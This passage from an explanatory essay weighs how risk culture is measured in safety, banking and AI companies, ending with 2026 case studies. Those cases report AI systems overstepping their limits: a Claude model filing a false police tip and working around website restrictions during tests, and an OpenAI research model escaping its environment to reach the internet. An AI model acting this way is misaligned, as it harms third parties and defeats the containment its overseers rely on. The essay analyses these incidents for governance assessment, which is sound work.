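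*How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) cites both meta-analyses when it calls safety climate a "robust predictor" of safety outcomes. That is fair if "robust" means that studies consistently find the link, but a consistent link can still be small. Underreporting may also make the link look weaker than it is. Beus and colleagues mention a government audit suggesting that workers fail to report up to two thirds of injuries and illnesses, partly for fear of punishment or of losing a bonus. If people hide more injuries where the culture is bad, the worst workplaces will look safer than they are.

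### Counting words in bank reports

Text analysis does not require access to staff. In *Risk Culture in Banks*, Bianchi, Farina and Fiordelisi (2016) compiled a list of 9,361 words and word combinations from the terms the FSB uses to describe its four indicators, plus synonyms. They then used software to calculate the share of sentences containing them in the annual, governance and risk reports of 147 large European banks from 2004 to 2014. They compared each bank with others in the same country and year because disclosure rules differ.

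Banks with higher scores set aside less money for bad loans, a fairly strong result. The link with overall stability, measured as capital and profits relative to the swings in profits, was much weaker. It was significant only at the 10% level, and only after the researchers controlled for country. They found no relationship with banks' capital ratios. Higher scores also went with higher profits, but this may be because profitable banks can afford more staff to write the reports.

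The FSB published its indicators in 2014, the last year of the sample, so almost none of these banks could have written with the FSB's vocabulary in mind. But a bank can add the words if it knows its supervisor counts them.

### What a correlation means for a judge

Suppose a judge uses survey scores to divide organizations into a better half and a worse half. If the scores were worthless, an organization in the worse half would have a 50% chance of also being in the worse half on outcomes. If scores and outcomes are jointly normal (roughly, both follow bell curves and have a straight-line relationship), the chance is

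1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

where r is the size of the correlation and the arcsine is in radians.

To derive the formula, one can write the outcome as r times the culture score plus √(1 − r²) times a random part unrelated to culture. A plot of the culture score against the random part is a round cloud, so the share of points in any wedge drawn from its center depends only on the wedge's angle. Organizations in the worse half on both culture score and outcome fill a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r), so their share of all organizations is that angle divided by 2π. Dividing this share by one half, the share of organizations with worse culture scores, gives the formula.

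If culture scores correlate with outcomes at r = 0.3, an organization in the worse half on culture has about a 60% chance of also being in the worse half on outcomes. At 0.24, the correlation Beus and colleagues found between safety climate and later injuries, the chance is about 58%. Of 50 organizations in the worse half on culture, about 29 would later be in the worse half on outcomes and 21 would not. At 0.45, the highest correlation for the overall score in the nuclear study, the chance is still only 65%. Someone predicting outcomes from culture scores would need a correlation of about 0.71 to be right three times out of four.

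Surveys are more informative about organizations at the extremes. With r = 0.24, an organization in the worst tenth on culture has about a 67% chance of being in the worse half on outcomes. A regulator with too few inspectors could sensibly use a survey to decide where to send them first, but shouldn't use one to rank the organizations in the middle. These percentages are approximate because injuries and reactor shutdowns are rare, so their counts bunch up near zero instead of following a bell curve.

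### The survey before the Snorre Alpha blowout

In 2003 workers on Snorre Alpha, an oil and gas platform that Statoil operated off Norway, took part in a safety culture survey. In November 2004 the company lost control of a well there, and gas came up through the seabed around the platform. According to Equinor Industriminne, the industrial history site of Statoil's successor, 35 people stayed on board to fight the blowout after the others had left, although they could all have been killed if the gas had ignited.

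Stian Antonsen, a Norwegian safety researcher, compared the survey with the reports of two investigations into the blowout. The survey had given a largely favorable picture of the platform's safety culture. It had missed nearly all of the problems the investigators described: people who did not follow the company's own governing documents, poor risk assessments, managers who were too little involved, and breaches of the rules on the barriers that keep gas in a well. In *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) blamed a "culture of business performance optimization" that had absorbed safety-critical work, a pressure that a survey about putting safety first should detect.

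Like INSAG after Chernobyl, the investigators worked backward from a disaster, and platforms that never had a blowout may have had similar failings. Wackers and Coeckelbergh credit the crew's imagination with saving the platform, which suggests that the culture was not uniformly bad. When correlations are as low as 0.24, some organizations with good scores will still have serious accidents.

Still, the case shows a gap in the statistics, because researchers have tested climate surveys mainly against frequent, minor events. Major accidents are too rare for such tests, and falls and cuts may have different causes from blowouts. In the nuclear study, the overall survey score correlated significantly with unplanned shutdowns but not with the staff accident rate in either year. A survey that predicts one kind of harm may therefore predict another poorly.

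### Better records or a better culture?

Ashby and colleagues, the British academics who responded to the FSB's draft, carried out more than 60 interviews, focus groups and workshops over 18 months, mainly at British banks and insurers. Some of these firms complained that supervisors wanted paperwork for things that had worked well without it. One was confident that its risk culture was good but had trouble proving this to supervisors, especially in parts of the business where people acted quickly and wrote little down. In the worst cases, they reported, one firm could appear to have a worse culture than another only because the other was better at documenting what it did. They thought staff surveys did not solve the problem, because surveys too provide "only indirect observations of behaviour at best".

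This evidence is limited because firms that dislike supervision have an incentive to call their own culture good, and Ashby and colleagues didn't test whether the firms with less paperwork had fewer losses. But the argument doesn't depend on those firms being right. If two banks behave identically and only one keeps minutes, an assessor who relies on minutes will rate them differently.

The FSB said its final guidance took account of the public responses, but it kept the clause that a bank's willingness to document what supports its risk culture "should form part of the supervisor's overall assessment". There is a reasonable case for the clause, because a bank that refuses to write down who approved a large risk makes it hard for anyone, including its own board, to learn from the outcome. But supervisors go wrong when they treat the amount of documentation as a measure of the culture.

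Ashby and colleagues also argued that no single culture suits every firm, even among similar businesses. They suggested that the FSB describe a bank that takes large risks and still has a sound risk culture. They wrote that if the public would not want such a bank to exist, it is because the public wants less risk than the bank's directors do, and that calling the culture bad confuses the issue. Morrow and colleagues similarly accepted that plants with quite different cultures may be equally safe, and noted that nobody had established a score that separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one.

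This rules out a universal pass mark, but some measurement is still possible. Staff at one bank may debate a loan in a formal committee and staff at another across a desk, but a supervisor can still ask both banks whether bad news reached the people who had to decide.

### Combining several kinds of evidence

Supervisors can answer much of this criticism by drawing on several instruments. The FSB's draft, to which Ashby and colleagues were responding, already told supervisors to gather evidence from all their activities and listed employee surveys, independent reviews, internal reports and conversations with the board. Ashby and colleagues welcomed this openness but thought the FSB underestimated how much supervisors' own preference for audit trails would shape their findings.

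Combining indicators helps more when they are less correlated with each other. Suppose two indicators each have a correlation of 0.3 with outcomes. Their best combination has a correlation with outcomes of 0.3 × √(2/(1 + c)), where c is the correlation between the indicators. If they are uncorrelated, the result is 0.42, and the judge's chance of being right about an organization in the worse half rises from 60% to 64%. But in the bank reports that Bianchi and colleagues analyzed, the scores for tone from the top and accountability had a correlation of 0.76 with each other. At that level, the combination reaches only 0.32 and the chance stays at about 60%, so using four indicators from the same annual report is not much better than using one.

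A survey and a check of actual work may give different results, and the difference is useful. On Snorre Alpha, comparing a few well plans with the company's rules might have revealed what the questionnaire did not. A bank supervisor can make a similar check by picking one risky decision, reading the messages sent at the time, and asking anyone who objected what happened next. This requires no new paperwork, so it avoids rewarding the firm with the best files. However, it depends on the bank supervisor's right to read the messages and question staff, which most other outsiders lack.

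## Judging the risk culture of an AI company

A hospital that wants to buy a chatbot has to decide whether to trust the developer, but it can't read the company's internal messages or question its engineers. Investors also have to decide whether to trust the company, as does any regulator choosing which companies to inspect first. In some US states, a court may have to judge the company too, because legislators have written NIST's guidance into law.

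### NIST's guidance in Colorado and Texas law

Colorado gave the AI RMF an important legal role and then removed it. The Colorado AI Act of 2024 required companies that used AI for consequential decisions about people to take reasonable care. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that they could demonstrate this by maintaining a risk management program consistent with the AI RMF. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the new law drops the duty of care, the required risk management program and the affirmative defenses. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

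Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, a defense that took effect on 1 January 2026 covers companies that discover their own violations in one of four ways: outside feedback, testing, following state agencies' guidelines, or "an internal review process". The reference to NIST is attached to the internal review process. On the natural reading, a company relying on internal review needs both a review that found the violation and substantial compliance with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework. A company that discovers the violation by testing doesn't need the framework. DLA Piper (2025) described the defense more broadly, as protecting companies that substantially comply with such a framework.

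This version of the defense rewards something close to GOVERN 4.3, since a company that never looks for problems can't use it. It will probably matter in few cases, because only the state attorney general can sue, the company first gets 60 days to fix the violation, and several of the bans apply only when a company intends the harm, as with a system meant to encourage suicide. If a case did reach court, a judge would have to decide what "substantially complies" means for guidance that sets no threshold for compliance. The attorney general can require a company to disclose a system's known limitations and describe how it monitors the system, but could request evidence about whether staff objected only under a catch-all for other documents the investigation reasonably needs.

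### A maturity model built on the AI RMF

NIST has not published a scoring system for the AI RMF, so Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) built one in *Evolving AI Risk Management*. Their maturity model has about 60 statements in nine topics, such as "We regularly evaluate and document security issues related to this AI system". The assessor uses only the statements that fit the system's current stage, and can score whole topics instead of individual statements.

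The assessor rates each statement or topic low, medium or high on three things:

- Coverage: how much of what NIST recommends the company does.
- Robustness: whether the work is regular, systematic and adaptable, with trained people, enough resources and the involvement of senior management.
- Input diversity: whether different kinds of people inside and outside the company contribute.

A low rating is worth one point, a medium two and a high three. The total is then converted to a score: 3 points gives a score of 1; 4 or 5 points, a score of 2; 6 or 7 points, a score of 3; 8 points, a score of 4; and 9 points, a score of 5. Of the 27 combinations of ratings, 13 produce a score of 3, so very different companies can get the middle score. One might have thorough, well-funded reviews with no input from outside the product team (high, high, low), while another might be rated medium on all three.

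Dotan and colleagues' model covers GOVERN 4 only briefly. It links 4.1 to a single statement, "We implement practices to foster critical thinking about AI risks", which leaves out the "safety-first" half of NIST's phrase. It links 4.2 to two statements about documenting positive and negative impacts. No statement is labeled 4.3, although several with other labels concern incidents. The critical-thinking statement is one of four under the topic "Culture", and a company could satisfy the other three by writing policies, documenting roles and running training.

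The pattern of scores in the model is more useful than any single score. An assessor can average the scores for the statements under each NIST function. Dotan and colleagues suggest that a company that scores well on GOVERN but poorly on the other three functions may be writing policies that it doesn't carry out. They have reason to suspect this, because some of them found in an earlier study that in 2022, 76% of large companies reported AI ethics commitments, specialist staff or public advocacy, while 2% reported keeping an incident log.

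To demonstrate the scoring, Dotan and colleagues used public documents to rate how two companies measure risk. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, got a 1 for a 1,200-word statement on safety from April 2023. The language-learning company Duolingo got a 3 for an 18-page set of standards for its English test. But OpenAI's score depended heavily on which document the researchers rated, because the company had also published a detailed 27-page plan for catastrophic risks, which they thought suggested high robustness in that one area.

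They expect assessors to disagree, with "vast variations" in how people apply the guidelines. To address this, they require assessors to give evidence for each score and to distinguish between finding no evidence that a company does something and finding evidence that it doesn't. A hospital comparing suppliers would probably find the written reasons more useful than the scores.

### The EU's "healthy risk culture"

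The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to the subject of GOVERN 4. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, which is for developers of the most capable models, commits signatories to promoting a "healthy risk culture" among the people responsible for systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from those models. The Code gives seven example indicators of such a culture.

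| Indicator | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff | What leaders say in public |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk | Almost nothing, unless a dispute leaks |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Reporting lines, if the company publishes them, but rarely bonuses |
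| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework | Nothing, unless the company releases the results |
| Staff use internal reporting channels and the company acts on the reports | Nothing, unless the company releases figures |
| The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | Whether the policy is on the company's website |
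| The company doesn't retaliate against workers who inform the authorities about systemic risks | Lawsuits and public complaints, but not quiet settlements |

The first three indicators closely resemble the FSB's for banks. The survey indicator avoids the weakness of the nuclear survey's items on personal responsibility, because it measures whether staff feel comfortable speaking up, not whether they think they should.

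Outsiders can easily check only the whistleblower policy, and they can't see whether managers remind anyone of it. The indicators are examples, so a signatory could promote a healthy risk culture in other ways. The list is more useful to the European Commission's AI Office than to the public, because the office can request documents that customers can't.

An assessor also has to find all the relevant documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that fall under the AI Act, but the company still keeps its older Preparedness Framework, including for practices that go beyond its legal duties. An assessor who reads only the first could miss commitments in the second.

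### Ratings of frontier developers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates the published safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria cover governance as well as identifying, analyzing and treating risks. The scores were low, from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, which means that much of what each framework lacked was already in a competitor's framework.

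These ratings measure commitments, so the British firms' objection about paperwork applies here too. A developer could raise its score just by promising more. But outsiders can compare a written commitment with the company's later conduct. If a company promises to pause at a certain level of risk, people can ask whether it did.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, uses a wider range of evidence. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, a panel of experts graded eight developers on 35 indicators, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. The index includes some evidence of conduct, such as how models perform on safety tests, but its governance grades depend more on policies and on what companies say about themselves.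 Because the institute campaigns on AI risks, there is reason to read the experts' explanations as well as the grades.

### Whistleblower protection

The institute's July 2025 edition reported that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy, which put OpenAI ahead on the sixth indicator in the EU Code. However, OpenAI published the policy after journalists revealed in 2024 that departing employees had faced the loss of vested shares unless they signed agreements not to criticize the company. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms. An assessor who looked only at published policies could not have known about the terms before the leak, and would have given OpenAI top marks once it published its whistleblowing policy.

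California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report serious dangers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the person who reported. But the act mainly protects staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents, and the dangers it covers are catastrophic ones that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. NIST suggests much broader protection. Under the California act, an engineer who noticed that a model had sent a form to the wrong website would probably have to rely on the company's own policy for protection.

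### Anthropic and the false police tip

A case similar to that example occurred on 18 July 2026, when Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip from Anthropic. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to officers.

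Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes this kind of behavior and others, including cases in which Claude worked around restrictions on websites. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

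The disclosure is good evidence for GOVERN 4.2, on communicating impacts. The tip was in a spam folder and the police didn't know about it, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet without anyone finding out. It also notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. But Anthropic left out the organizations' names and some details, and it judged for itself that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The omissions are sensible, since the organizations had asked for them and details could expose weaknesses in other people's websites. The judgment about impact deserves more scrutiny. In Philadelphia, the harm was small because a spam filter that Anthropic didn't control caught the tip, so the event was a near miss as well as an incident.

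The delay counts against Anthropic under 4.3, on identifying incidents. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a report that the company discovered the tip more than two months after Claude sent it. If so, Anthropic discovered it no earlier than 18 September and told the police within 19 days. Most of the 81-day delay would then have happened because Anthropic hadn't noticed the tip, rather than because it chose to hide it.

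Failing to notice is still a weakness, especially since Anthropic already had reason to look. It had disclosed more serious cybersecurity incidents on 30 July. By 1 September it had paused some training and moved teams to security work, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. Disrupting its own work this way counts in Anthropic's favor under 4.1. But the tip apparently stayed undiscovered for at least another two and a half weeks. Perhaps the investigators were looking for break-ins rather than ordinary forms, or had too many records to read.

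Cutting off live web access is also evidence for 4.1, because the company gave up realistic tests to prevent a repeat, but it is weaker evidence than a precaution taken in advance. Anyone who asked what could go wrong when a model performs invented tasks on random live webpages might have foreseen that some pages would contain forms that real people read. Either nobody with influence asked, or somebody did and lost the argument, and these would be very different findings about the company's culture.

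An assessor would need inside information to tell them apart. The most useful would be the record of who approved the July test and whether anyone objected, when and how the discovery was made, and any earlier staff reports that went unanswered. It would also help to know how many of the test's actions Anthropic has since reviewed, because a handful of cases found in a small sample would suggest a wider problem than the same number found in a full search.

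Some of this access is possible. For its earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic set terms under which METR, an independent evaluator, would receive transcripts and staff could share confidential information. It also published one of the transcripts. Transcripts show what a model did, but an evaluator would have to ask staff whether their colleagues had seen the problem coming.

### OpenAI's pause by the same questions

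OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment.

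OpenAI stopped its most valuable work for 11 days, which is strong evidence that it put safety before production during that time. It also acted much faster than Anthropic did over the police tip. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates the escape to the weekend the pause began. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because a model leaving a closed environment should set off alarms, while one form among many is easy to miss. This was also OpenAI's second pause, and the security upgrades it had made after an earlier incident had proved insufficient. A safety-first culture also requires learning enough from the first pause to avoid a second.

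OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. If the reviewers are independent and can refuse approval, this is effective challenge at the points where it matters most. An outsider can't tell from a description of the process whether the reviewers meet those two conditions. The company can also cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but the order has to come from someone who is willing to give it and won't suffer for a false alarm.

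On 28 September, three days before training resumed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases, meaning complete evidence-based arguments about risk, as something OpenAI was still working toward. An assessor with inside access could ask for the documentation behind the 1 October restart, check whether it existed before the decision, and find out who had the authority to block the restart. The assessor could also ask how many models the new reviews have sent back and, if there are none, read what the reviewers wrote about the models they let through.
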